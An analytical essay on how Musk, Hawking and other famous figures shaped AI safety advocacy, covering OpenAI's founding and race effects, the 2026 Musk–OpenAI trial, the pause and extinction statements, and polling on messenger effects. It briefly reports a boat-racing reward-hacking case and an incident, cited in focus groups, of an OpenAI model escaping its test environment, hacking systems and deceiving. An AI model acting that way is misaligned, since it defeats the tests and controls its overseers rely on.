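The most common defence of OpenAI is that it joined a race that others had already started. The founders' emails contain some evidence of this. In one from February 2016, Brockman listed what competitors were paying. Facebook had verbally offered one of OpenAI's founding researchers about $1.25 million a year, and Google was paying another researcher $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares. Companies do not pay such salaries unless they are already competing hard. In January 2016 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten a professional at the board game Go, about a decade earlier than most experts expected. DeepMind must have begun that work well before OpenAI existed.

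This defence is stronger for AI in general than for language models. Google, Facebook and Baidu would have spent billions without Musk. But OpenAI took language models further than its competitors were willing to, and ChatGPT made the rest of the industry hurry. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind these models, so somebody would probably have built a similar product within a few years. That delay could still have mattered a great deal if safety researchers are short of time.

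Some people on LessWrong thought that OpenAI, which had fewer resources than DeepMind, had made the world safer by showing early what was possible. One commenter suggested that if DeepMind had built the first large language model, there might have been less time between the first clear sign of danger and the danger itself. Bengio's change of mind supports this, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 alarmed him when earlier warnings had not. In that sense OpenAI's products did more to persuade leading researchers than Musk's speeches had, but they did so by bringing what Musk feared much closer.

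OpenAI also employed many of the people who turned AI safety into an experimental field. Months before the launch, Altman, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever discussed the project over dinner with Amodei, Olah and Christiano, who all later worked there. Metz describes an OpenAI experiment that became a standard example of reward hacking. A system learned to play a boat-racing game by collecting as many points as possible, and it spun in circles, rammed other boats and hit stone walls because that earned more points than racing.

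In 2017 Christiano and Amodei worked with Legg and other DeepMind researchers on a way to teach a system goals that are hard to write down. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program learns from these choices to predict which behaviour the person would prefer, and the system practises until it scores well by that prediction. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices. The project is some evidence against Yudkowsky's charge, because researchers at the rival laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind were cooperating on safety eighteen months after OpenAI's launch.

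Even this success is hard to count as a pure gain. OpenAI later used the same method to make its language models helpful enough to sell. Most of its best-known safety researchers had left by 2021, and several founded Anthropic, which became another competitor. A critic on LessWrong argued that these researchers could probably have found jobs at DeepMind instead. Some could have, but OpenAI gave safety researchers unusual influence in its early years, and DeepMind might not have hired as many.

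The evidence supports a narrower charge than Yudkowsky's. OpenAI probably brought forward the commercial race in language models and made an agreement among the leaders harder to reach. Whether that worsened humanity's chances depends on how much the early warning and the safety research were worth, and experts still disagree about both.

### Musk's fame and Musk's money

OpenAI needed money, scientists and computers, and Musk's fame and wealth helped with each of them in different proportions.

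Musk's money mattered less than the announcement implied. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), he gave under $45 million while OpenAI was a non-profit, and other donors together gave over $90 million. Reports of the trial put his donations at $38 million. He gave less than 5% of the promised billion and at most a third of what the non-profit received. Even $38 million was nearly four times his gift to FLI, and more than AI Impacts estimates the whole AI safety field spent between 2014 and 2017.

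The promise of $1 billion had more effect than the donations because it led researchers to believe that OpenAI would still exist in a few years. They believed this because Musk could afford to pay and because of his record. They would have had less reason to think that an unknown billionaire would keep the same promise or that the project would succeed.

Musk's fame helped OpenAI most in recruiting. In his June 2015 email, Altman told Musk that his public support would be "really helpful for recruiting" even if he gave little of his time. Musk wrote in December that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. He also says that he persuaded Sutskever to leave Google while its founders tried to keep Sutskever, and that Page never spoke to Musk again. The emails confirm at least that Musk was waiting anxiously for Sutskever's answer on the day of the launch.

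The warnings probably helped OpenAI recruit. Its founders told recruits that the pay was low but the goal was right, and Altman reported that the new staff were joking that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. Public concern about AI made the offer more attractive, because researchers who might have avoided an ordinary start-up could accept lower pay at this one and feel that they were reducing the danger. The safety cause was meant to slow down careless development, but it also made it cheaper to start a new competitor.

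Musk also claims credit for OpenAI's computing power. He testified that only he could get Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, to answer the phone. He may well have helped OpenAI reach Microsoft, but by September 2016 Altman was sending him Microsoft's offer of $60 million of computing for $10 million. Microsoft made its far larger investments after Musk left the board in 2018.

Without Musk, Altman would still have had the idea and a list of other wealthy people to ask. He might have raised enough to start a laboratory, but he would have been less likely to hire Sutskever and the rest of the founding team so quickly. Musk's reputation as a builder of companies was probably harder to replace than his donations. His public warnings about AI, including his remark about demons, gave Altman a good reason to approach him, but that reputation did not depend on them.

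### The governors and Zuckerberg

Musk remained outspoken about AI while he held a position at OpenAI. On 15 July 2017 he told a meeting of American state governors in Rhode Island that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation. He wanted governments to regulate it before a disaster instead of waiting until afterwards, as they normally would. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, was surprised that anyone would propose rules before knowing what they were dealing with. Musk replied that the government's first task was to learn more about the technology.

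AI researchers responded much as they had in 2015. Pedro Domingos, a machine learning professor at the University of Washington, answered on Twitter with a sigh. Calo's remark about the death in a self-driving Tesla also followed this speech. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, pointed out that most people who called AI an existential threat did not work in the field, and asked what behaviour Musk wanted to change. This was a good question, because even a governor who agreed with Musk entirely would not have known what to put in a bill, although Musk's suggestion that officials first inform themselves was sensible.

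Eight days later the Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg called such talk "pretty irresponsible" in a live video. Musk replied on Twitter that he had discussed this with Zuckerberg, whose "understanding of the subject is limited". The two had disagreed for almost three years. On 19 November 2014 Zuckerberg had invited Musk to dinner with two executives and two leading Facebook researchers, one of them LeCun. The guests tried to convince Musk that he was wrong, but he did not change his mind. When a New York Times reporter asked him in the spring of 2016 about Zuckerberg calling his fears "hysterical", Musk answered that any powerful technology was a double-edged sword and that this was why he had helped to create OpenAI.

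The quarrel could harm the field because a reader who knew only about it might think that AI risk was a matter of taste between two very rich men, neither of them a scientist. At a private conference in March 2018, Etzioni told the audience that the people on Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers, not AI researchers. He called the case for worrying about superintelligence "very much a fringe argument". By then people were using Musk's name as shorthand for a position that Russell and Legg also held.

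But there is little sign that the quarrels changed anyone's mind. Etzioni had made nearly the same argument against Bostrom in 2016. LeCun argued with Musk over dinner in November 2014, signed FLI's open letter within weeks, and attended its Asilomar conference in January 2017, but he remained a sceptic throughout. Hassabis, whom Musk feared, told Metz that Musk's and Zuckerberg's views were both extreme, and that researchers should use the quiet years to prepare.

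### xAI and the lawsuit

Musk's break with OpenAI began with a dispute over money and control. By 2017 the founders had decided that they needed billions of dollars, and therefore a for-profit company. According to OpenAI's account, summarised by Euronews (2026), Musk wanted a majority of the shares, control of the board and the job of chief executive, and held back his funding during the negotiations. He also wanted to merge OpenAI with Tesla. Altman testified that the other founders thought no single person should control artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). The witnesses for this account were Musk's opponents in court, but emails OpenAI published confirm that he supported raising much more money.

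In July 2023, a few months after signing the call for a pause in AI development, Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. In 2015 he could argue that nobody was competing with Google, but by 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all were, and xAI mainly added another competitor. Its chatbot, Grok, has posted racist messages and generated sexual images of real adults without their consent and explicit images of children, as Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) noted during the trial.

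Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had taken his donations for a charity and turned it into a business. The trial began in Oakland, California, on 28 April 2026, and Musk was the first witness. He presented himself as a defender of AI safety and said that people building AGI should not have to make a profit. Under questioning, he acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company. He also said that xAI had "partly" trained its models on the outputs of OpenAI's models, according to *AISN #73*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

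His opponents did not look much better. Brockman had written in his journal that taking the non-profit from Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt", and in another entry had wondered how to make $1 billion. He told the court that his share of OpenAI might now be worth close to $30 billion. Axios concluded that neither side had offered a reassuring story about how to govern AI.

On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. It did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted the verdict, and Musk said he would appeal.

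The litigation has continued over matters that have little to do with keeping AI under control. In June another judge dismissed a claim by xAI that OpenAI had induced one of its former engineers to steal trade secrets (South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). A jury in Texas is due to hear a third case in March 2027, in which Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the chatbot market (凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026)). Apple has already settled that case.

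### Did the quarrels damage trust in AI safety?

No one seems to have surveyed people on whether Musk's behaviour made them trust AI safety researchers less. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, said the trial was "not looking good for any of them". In Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026), she called this unfortunate for the AI industry when public opinion of AI was already poor and worsening. But the safety field's reputation is separate from the industry's, and people who distrust AI companies may be more willing to listen to someone who wants to restrain those companies.

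The trial damaged Musk's standing as a messenger. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, did not dispute that AGI could be dangerous, but suggested that Musk worried about safety mostly when somebody else was in charge. Outside the jury's hearing, the judge remarked that it was "ironic" for Musk to start a company in the same field despite these risks. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) reported that she also suspected many people would not want to put "the future of humanity in Mr. Musk's hands". When Musk told the jury that AI could kill everyone, she stopped him and ordered him not to mention extinction again. The jurors therefore heard much more about his motives than about whether he was right.

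Someone who watched this could conclude that warnings about AI are a cover for ambition. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has made a similar accusation against AI executives who predict catastrophe, saying they have "a god complex", though he seems to have meant Amodei. Musk added to the suspicion, but it would fall on anyone who sells a technology while warning about it.

Politicians were paying more attention to AI safety in the same weeks. In the headline of its May 2026 newsletter, the Center for AI Safety announced both Musk's defeat and the arrival of AI safety in mainstream politics. The American and Chinese presidents had discussed working together on guardrails. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders had called for international coordination, and more than 60 allies of President Trump had signed a letter asking the government to vet new models before their release. The Center attributes the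 change mainly to new models that could carry out complex cyberattacks. It campaigns on AI risk and so has an interest in announcing its success, but these events are public, and any harm the trial did was too small to stop them.

The earlier quarrels look similar. In June 2018, less than a year after the dispute with Zuckerberg, Dafoe told Metz that people could now discuss the risks of AI "without seeming like you are lost in science fiction". Dafoe was not neutral, since he ran a programme on AI governance at Bostrom's institute, but that also put him in a good position to notice if people had stopped engaging with him. His account shows only that Musk's quarrels did not prevent the subject from becoming respectable, which might have happened faster without Musk.

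The LessWrong debate offers some direct evidence of strain inside the field. An OpenAI employee of more than five years wrote that conversations about whether the company was making extinction more likely had left them "deeply uncomfortable and anxious" countless times, and that newer colleagues were suffering too. Other participants feared that public criticism would start a culture war between OpenAI and people working on alignment. The employee thought Musk was largely irrelevant by then because he had not been involved for years. The company he had helped start caused more of the distrust than anything he later said.

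### What people could have foreseen in 2015

The danger of adding a competitor was plain from the start. In his first email, Altman proposed getting to AI before Google, and Alexander described the race within a week of the launch. The founders also saw some of the danger in their own work. In November 2015 Altman planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Even then, there was reason to doubt that a few directors would hold back such a technology while their rivals advanced.

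The founders did not foresee how expensive AI would become, and this led to most of the later trouble. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that researchers could not build AI because they lacked key ideas. He wrote that large clusters of computers helped but mattered less than top people, whom a non-profit with a generous donor could afford. OpenAI says it realized in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing, and in July that year Sutskever still thought the hardware for AGI could cost less than $10 billion. Without those costs, OpenAI would have had much less reason to become a business or depend on Microsoft, and Musk might have had no reason to sue.

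No one could reasonably have predicted ChatGPT, either. In the same email, Sutskever admitted that the field was "doing pretty badly with language right now". People who blame Musk for starting the race in language models are judging him by an outcome his own chief scientist did not expect. Critics could have known that OpenAI would speed up AI somewhat, but not that it would change the whole industry.

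Musk's departure was equally hard to predict in detail. Altman testified that Musk left because he no longer believed OpenAI could be a "serious counterweight" to DeepMind (SiliconANGLE (2026)). Nobody in 2015 could have known that he would then start a rival company and spend years in court. But there had been an early sign that he would want to build AI as well as warn about it. A few weeks after the dinner at Zuckerberg's house, around the time FLI was preparing its Puerto Rico conference, he phoned LeCun to ask for the names of top AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

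## Separating the effect of fame from other causes

If Musk, Hawking and Gates had said and given nothing in 2014 and 2015, Bostrom would still have published his book, and Tallinn could still have paid for a conference that DeepMind's founders helped to plan. FLI would have needed another donor for its grants, and far fewer newspapers would have reported the open letter. It is harder to say whether the field would have reached the same point a year or two later anyway, because several other developments were moving it in the same direction.

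### Other causes at work in 2014

Bostrom's book, unlike their fame, can explain why Musk and Gates sounded so alike. Both men recommended it, Musk in the tweet that compared AI with nuclear weapons. The book also gave sceptical readers such as Karnofsky a long argument to check, which a tweet did not. But Musk's tweet must have sold some copies, though nobody seems to have measured how many. Some of what people credit to Musk's fame is therefore the influence of the book, which reached a larger audience through him.

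Russell's advocacy explains the research better than the celebrities' statements do. He raised the problem on a panel at the main international AI conference in 2013, before any of the celebrities spoke. His group then wrote several of the early technical papers on how machines can learn what people want. A student who heard Hawking on the BBC might have become worried, but would not have learned of a problem to work on. Russell's advocacy doesn't explain the headlines, though, because editors left his name out of them.

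Progress in deep learning explains when interest rose and why it kept growing long after the celebrity warnings. Nerlich searched a news database for English-language articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk" and found more than 2,000 since 2005, with a marked rise from around 2017, not in 2014 or 2015. She attributes the rise to advances in machine learning and growing ethical concern about algorithms. Musk's speech to the governors was also in 2017, so he could have contributed. The search also undercounts early celebrity coverage, because it would have missed articles that quoted only Musk's usual phrase, "existential threat", or Hawking's warning to the BBC that AI could end the human race.

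After ChatGPT's release, the Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group, asked Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction in the next century. The share who mentioned AI rose from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023. The group calls this growth of 178%, but it is an increase of 78%, from about 24 people to 43 in samples that appear to have been 350 each. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a rise of that size. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, since at least 80% of the April participants had heard of it, although FLI's pause letter came out between the two surveys.

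The December figure may be more revealing. Eight years after Musk and Hawking first warned that AI might wipe out humanity, only about one person in fifteen named AI without prompting. There is no comparable figure from 2013, so they may have raised that share, but by no more than about seven percentage points.

Most of the philanthropic money after 2016 came from funders who were already interested in AI safety. Both Open Philanthropy and Tallinn had started before any of the celebrities spoke.

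Some of what happened is hard to explain by any of these causes. Without famous names, the press would probably not have taken such a sudden interest in the winter of 2014–15, and an open letter about research priorities would not have gained thousands of signatures within days. Musk's involvement in both FLI and OpenAI also had no obvious substitute.

Dividing the credit between researchers and celebrities into shares that add up to 100% would be a mistake. FLI says that Musk gave his $10 million because leading researchers had said safety mattered. Reporters covered the researchers' letter largely because Musk and Hawking had signed it. If both accounts are right, removing either group would have removed much of the result, so each could claim nearly all the credit.

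### Two earlier warnings

Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired in April 2000. He warned about robots, genetically engineered organisms and nanotechnology (building devices from individual molecules). He worried most that all three might copy themselves, so that a single accident or malicious act could spread out of control. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous research.

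The essay attracted a lot of attention. Joy debated it at Stanford that spring with the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed him, and people who worried about nanotechnology cited it for years. But no field of AI safety grew out of it. Yudkowsky did found MIRI's predecessor, the Singularity Institute, in 2000, but at first he wanted to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, the opposite of Joy's advice.

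Joy was famous among technologists and knew far more about computers than Hawking did, so his case counts against the idea that a well-known messenger is enough. He lacked nearly everything else that the field had in 2015. AI in 2000 could do little that frightened anyone. Joy asked researchers to stop working and offered them no new problem to work on. No organisation was ready to turn the publicity into grants, and no donor offered to fund them. Joy was also much less familiar to the general public than Hawking, so the two cases are not fully comparable.

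In 2008 and 2009, the main American AI association examined the long-term future of AI with a panel of experts and no celebrities. Horvitz and Selman led the panel of about two dozen researchers, which included Dietterich, Mitchell and Veloso, as well as Etzioni and Ng, who later became two of the best-known critics of the celebrity warnings. The panel was generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of human control of AI, but its members thought more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable.

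The panel's recommendation resembles FLI's 2015 research topics, which also included verification, but it had little visible effect. The panel made the front page of the New York Times, yet five years later MIRI and FHI were still spending almost all the money in the field. Horvitz did follow it up with a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford, which he announced in December 2014.

Dietterich and Veloso sat on the 2009 panel and won grants in 2015, which makes them useful for comparing the two efforts. They were respected scientists both times. The biggest difference was that FLI had money to offer, most of it from Musk. But deep learning had also advanced rapidly in between, so the money can't fully explain the later effort's success. The panel also reached a largely reassuring conclusion, so it is a poor test of what experts can achieve when they warn of a danger.

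### The pause letter

The technology was very different by March 2023, when FLI published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It had more than 1,000 early signatories (Goudarzi, 2023), including Musk, Bengio, Russell and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Many headlines led with Musk.

No major laboratory announced a pause. Some criticism of the letter was also more about Musk than its contents. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* compares the talk of extinction with Musk's promotion of the hyperloop, a transport system that exists only in theory. It claims that Musk promoted the hyperloop in 2013 to stop a high-speed railway in California, and that the same distraction worked again ten years later. This is a guess about his motives, and it can't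 apply to Bengio or Russell, who had no AI company to protect. Still, Musk's signature made it easier to attack the letter without discussing what it asked for.

Ordinary Americans liked the proposal. In early April YouGov asked 20,810 adults about it, and then ran a poll of 1,000 that randomly assigned people to one of three wordings. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 people a similar question later that month.

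| Poll | What people were told | Support a pause | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll | More than 1,000 technology leaders called for it | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, second poll | Nothing about the letter | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, second poll | More than 1,000 technology leaders called for it | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, second poll | The same, with a reply from critics | 60% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities | Some technology leaders were for it, others against | 51% | 25% |

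People supported a pause in every version, including the one that didn't mention the letter, so the result isn't evidence that the signatories had persuaded anybody. Support was also shallow. Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of adults worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives. Only 4% chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% chose nuclear war.

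### The extinction statement

Two months later the Center for AI Safety tried a different approach with its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. According to the page that presents the statement, the signatures were meant to create common knowledge of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. The Asilomar conference had done something similar in 2017, but in private.

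Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 Center for AI Safety statement. Goudarzi counted more than 350 signatories, about a third as many as the pause letter had early on. Gates also signed, but by then he was one supporter among many, and reporters could quote Turing Award winners.

Politicians responded more directly in 2023 than they had in 2015. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in a speech. AlgorithmWatch says that American and European documents from 2016 and 2021, by contrast, never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. This slightly overstates the contrast, since the 2016 documents did discuss AI getting out of control. In Britain, an adviser to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said in June that AI could be powerful enough to kill many people within two years. Nerlich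 notes that British newspapers were soon reporting that the United States would join Sunak's planned summit on the danger.

Critics still complained when scientists were the messengers, but they now asked who would profit instead of whether the speakers understood AI. A law professor wrote in Undark that most of the signatories were probably sincere, but that market forces also played a role and a public fixation on extinction could benefit the industry. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* treated the statement as possible hype, much as the magazine had treated Musk's and Hawking's warnings eight years earlier.

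For *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, Elsey and Moss (2023) polled 2,407 Americans a few days after the statement's release. They estimated that 59% of adults agreed with it and 26% disagreed. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 26%. That average is misleading because a minority gave very high numbers. Half the population would put the chance below 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%.

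The best available measure of the statement's effect is how much people worried. In April, Elsey and Moss estimated that 71% of adults worried about AI at most a little in their daily lives. In June, the figure was 68%. A randomly chosen adult from June would have had a 52% chance of being more worried than one from April, where 50% means no difference. Public worry barely changed after a warning from the field's most respected scientists that was covered worldwide. But the June poll came only days after the statement, and people may take longer to start worrying.

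People who disagreed with the CAIS statement often disputed the danger itself. According to *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, though some of them accepted that it posed other risks. Many thought other threats were more urgent. Better messengers might not have helped much with people who held these views.

Wilson complained on the Effective Altruism Forum that existential risk had mostly dropped out of major media conversations in the couple of years after the statement. This is one campaigner's impression, but it suggests that publicity can fade even when scientists attract it.

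### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 FLI used both expert and celebrity messengers. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, along with Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and the musician will.i.am. The organisers also looked for people who disagreed about nearly everything else, and the signatories included Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump.

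More than 100,000 people added their names within days. As with the thousands who signed in January 2015, this mainly shows how widely the news had spread. FLI also published a poll in which 64% of Americans thought people should not develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or should never develop it. But FLI conducted the poll before releasing the statement, so the signatories can't have caused the result. No government of a leading AI country adopted the prohibition, and the companies kept building more capable systems.

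The choice of famous signatories in 2025 was more sensible politically than the use of famous people in the 2014 warnings. Musk and Hawking had no particular standing with either American party in 2014, and nobody had chosen them with party politics in mind. By 2025 the organisers could see that a subject associated with a few technology billionaires might become partisan, and they picked signatories who made that less likely. We don't know whether this worked, because nobody seems to have tested how Bannon's followers or Rice's admirers reacted.

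### Why the cases are hard to compare

AI changed much more between these warnings than the messengers did. In 2000 Joy had to ask readers to imagine a dangerous robot. In 2015 people could point to AI that recognized images and played a few video games. By the spring of 2023 anyone with an internet connection could talk to a system that wrote fluent essays, and von der Leyen or Sunak might well have acted on that even without a famous person's warning. If Hinton had left Google in 2015 to warn about neural networks that labelled photographs, a newspaper would probably have profiled him, but governments probably wouldn't have held a summit.

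The texts also proposed different things. Nearly anyone could sign the 2015 letter because it recommended research. The pause letter called on competing companies to give up six months of work, and the 2025 statement called on governments to impose a ban. Nobody has yet managed to stop the industry, so a failure to stop it is weak evidence of how Musk's appeal compares with Hinton's.

The later cases were not independent of the earlier ones either. FLI organised two of the three recent appeals, and it had built its reputation on the 2015 letter and Musk's gift. Readers in 2023 had been hearing about killer robots and superintelligence for years, which may have made the scientists' warning easier to understand or easier to ignore. Hawking and Musk might have contributed a little to the success of the scientists' statement, though neither signed it.

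### Experiments on the messenger

An experiment could avoid these problems by giving everyone the same warning and changing only the name attached to it. Several studies come close, but none does exactly this.

YouGov's second poll is one of the closest to a test of fame alone. Support for a pause was 61% among people told about the 1,000 technology leaders and 57% among those who weren't. But only about 333 people got each wording, so a difference of up to seven or eight points could easily be chance. The longer wording also quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", so it changed the message as well as the messenger. It named no one, so some respondents may have thought of Musk, and others of Wozniak or nobody in particular.

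*Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes a study that used real celebrities. Alexia Georgiadis ran ten surveys of 50 people each. Participants named the events they thought most likely to cause human extinction, read an article or watched a video, and then answered again. The material included a video of Musk's warnings, a CNN report and a CNBC article about Hawking, and a video by the YouTube star PewDiePie. Depending on the item, between 26% and 64% of participants ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

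The study had no control group that saw something unrelated, so some of the change in people's answers may have come from asking them the same question twice with a hint in between. The items also differed in length, format and argument, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of the speaker.

The CNN report on Hawking shows how misleading the comparison can be. It did especially well, and one forum reader thought this might be because people saw Hawking as a genius rather than a political figure. Another reader pointed out that most of the video, from 1:20 to the end at 5:51, was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker. The CNBC article, which was mostly about Hawking, had unremarkable effects, so the CNN report may have done well simply because Barrat was a good speaker.

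In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with seven new items. The share of participants who became more aware of the danger was 48% for both a CNN interview with Russell and a Time article by Yudkowsky, and 52% for an item from The Economist. Two Fox News items were lowest, at around 30%, although one of them was about Hinton. The group suspected that trust in the outlet explained the difference, since more than 80% of participants trusted The Economist and CNN to some degree but only 55% to 62% trusted Fox. This is plausible, but each item had 50 participants, so the gap between 48% and 30% is nine people.

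The best-designed experiment concerns AI's effect on the environment rather than AI safety. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) preregistered their hypotheses and recruited a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. A control group read nothing. The others read a short positive or negative text about AI and the environment, from either a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

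| | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Positive text | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative text | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The messenger had almost no effect on people's responses, although the content of the text had a large one. The messenger clearly affected only one of the many outcomes, a preference for refrigerators with AI, and with so many outcomes that result could be a fluke. Brodeur and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on home heating that compared four kinds of messenger and also found an effect from the message but not from the messenger.

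If this applies to warnings about extinction, Hawking's name would have done little to persuade people who had already started reading. But neither messenger in the experiment was famous, and people may react more strongly to someone they admire or dislike. The experiment also made everyone read the text, and no experiment that does this can measure a celebrity's main contribution in 2014, which was to get people to read about the subject at all.

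The most recent evidence comes from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026. Conservative and liberal men and women used dials to record their reactions as they listened. In the first round, Engagious tried to make catastrophic risks believable by citing warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

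For the second round, Engagious replaced Musk, Altman and Amodei in the script with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizeable persuasive effect and says the incident made a seemingly speculative danger feel real. However, the comparison wasn't randomised, Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script, and the company gives no numbers. The three executives had also appeared together, so it is impossible to tell whether conservatives distrusted particular executives or company bosses in general.

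The result fits Neri and Cozman's 2019 argument, summarised in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), that experts' public statements can draw attention to threats that rest more on what experts say than on anything that has happened. In 2014 advocates had no incident to point to, so they had to rely on arguments and on the reputations of the people who made them. The subject may also have been so unpersuasive that no messenger could compensate for it. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested different messages, existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

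None of these studies can show whether Musk or Hawking persuaded people better than a computer scientist would have. Researchers could test this properly, simply and cheaply by attributing the same paragraph about losing control of AI at random to Musk, Russell, Hinton, a film star or nobody, then asking readers about their concern and support for regulation. They would need about 1,600 people for each version to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points. Run now, more than a decade later, the test could not show how people felt about Musk in 2014, before he sold a chatbot and took sides in American politics.

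### What safety researchers named as mistakes

People who work on AI safety have their own views about what has held it back. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, reports on interviews with 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024. One of the questions was whether the movement had made any big mistakes. These were the most common answers:

| Mistake | People who named it |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on abstract arguments | 9 |
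| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with the wider world | 6 |
| Helping to create the leading AI companies | 5 |
| Thinking too little for themselves | 4 |
| Campaigning for a pause | 3 |
| Neglecting the public and government policy | 3 |

Celebrity messengers are not on McLean's list. Their absence is only weak evidence that they did no harm, because McLean left out some less common answers and did not ask about celebrities directly. He chose people partly for their variety of opinion and partly because he could reach them, and nobody from MIRI was available. Some of them may also have joined the field long after 2015. But if many had believed that Musk and Hawking set their work back by years, the subject would probably have come up.

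The complaints about communication were mostly about insiders. Four people thought some advocates pushed views that were too extreme or strange, and the examples included Yudkowsky's certainty that things will go wrong and the protests of the campaign group PauseAI. By contrast, David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, thought the movement was too afraid of sensational phrases such as "AI might take over", which get attention and state the concern clearly. Krueger would presumably have objected less than Bengio did to Musk's comparison of developing AI to summoning a demon.

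Two other complaints suggest that the field had too little contact with outsiders. Some of the eight who called it insular wanted closer ties with academics, social scientists and people in AI ethics. The three who mentioned the public thought the field had long treated government policy as a dead end and hoped to solve the technical problems by itself. Hawking and Musk had given the field a large audience in 2015, but by this account it did little with that audience for years.

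The complaint most relevant to Musk came from Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, who pointed out that concern about safety had helped create OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. He compared this to finding that people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. Five of the 17 thought that the existence of these companies was probably bad. Jamie Bernardi was less sure about OpenAI, because ChatGPT had brought AI into the mainstream and led to a rush of interest among policymakers. Adam Gleave, who runs a safety research organisation, also counted creating hype about AI among the movement's big mistakes. Musk's speeches had added to the hype, but his part in creating the companies was as a co-founder of OpenAI.
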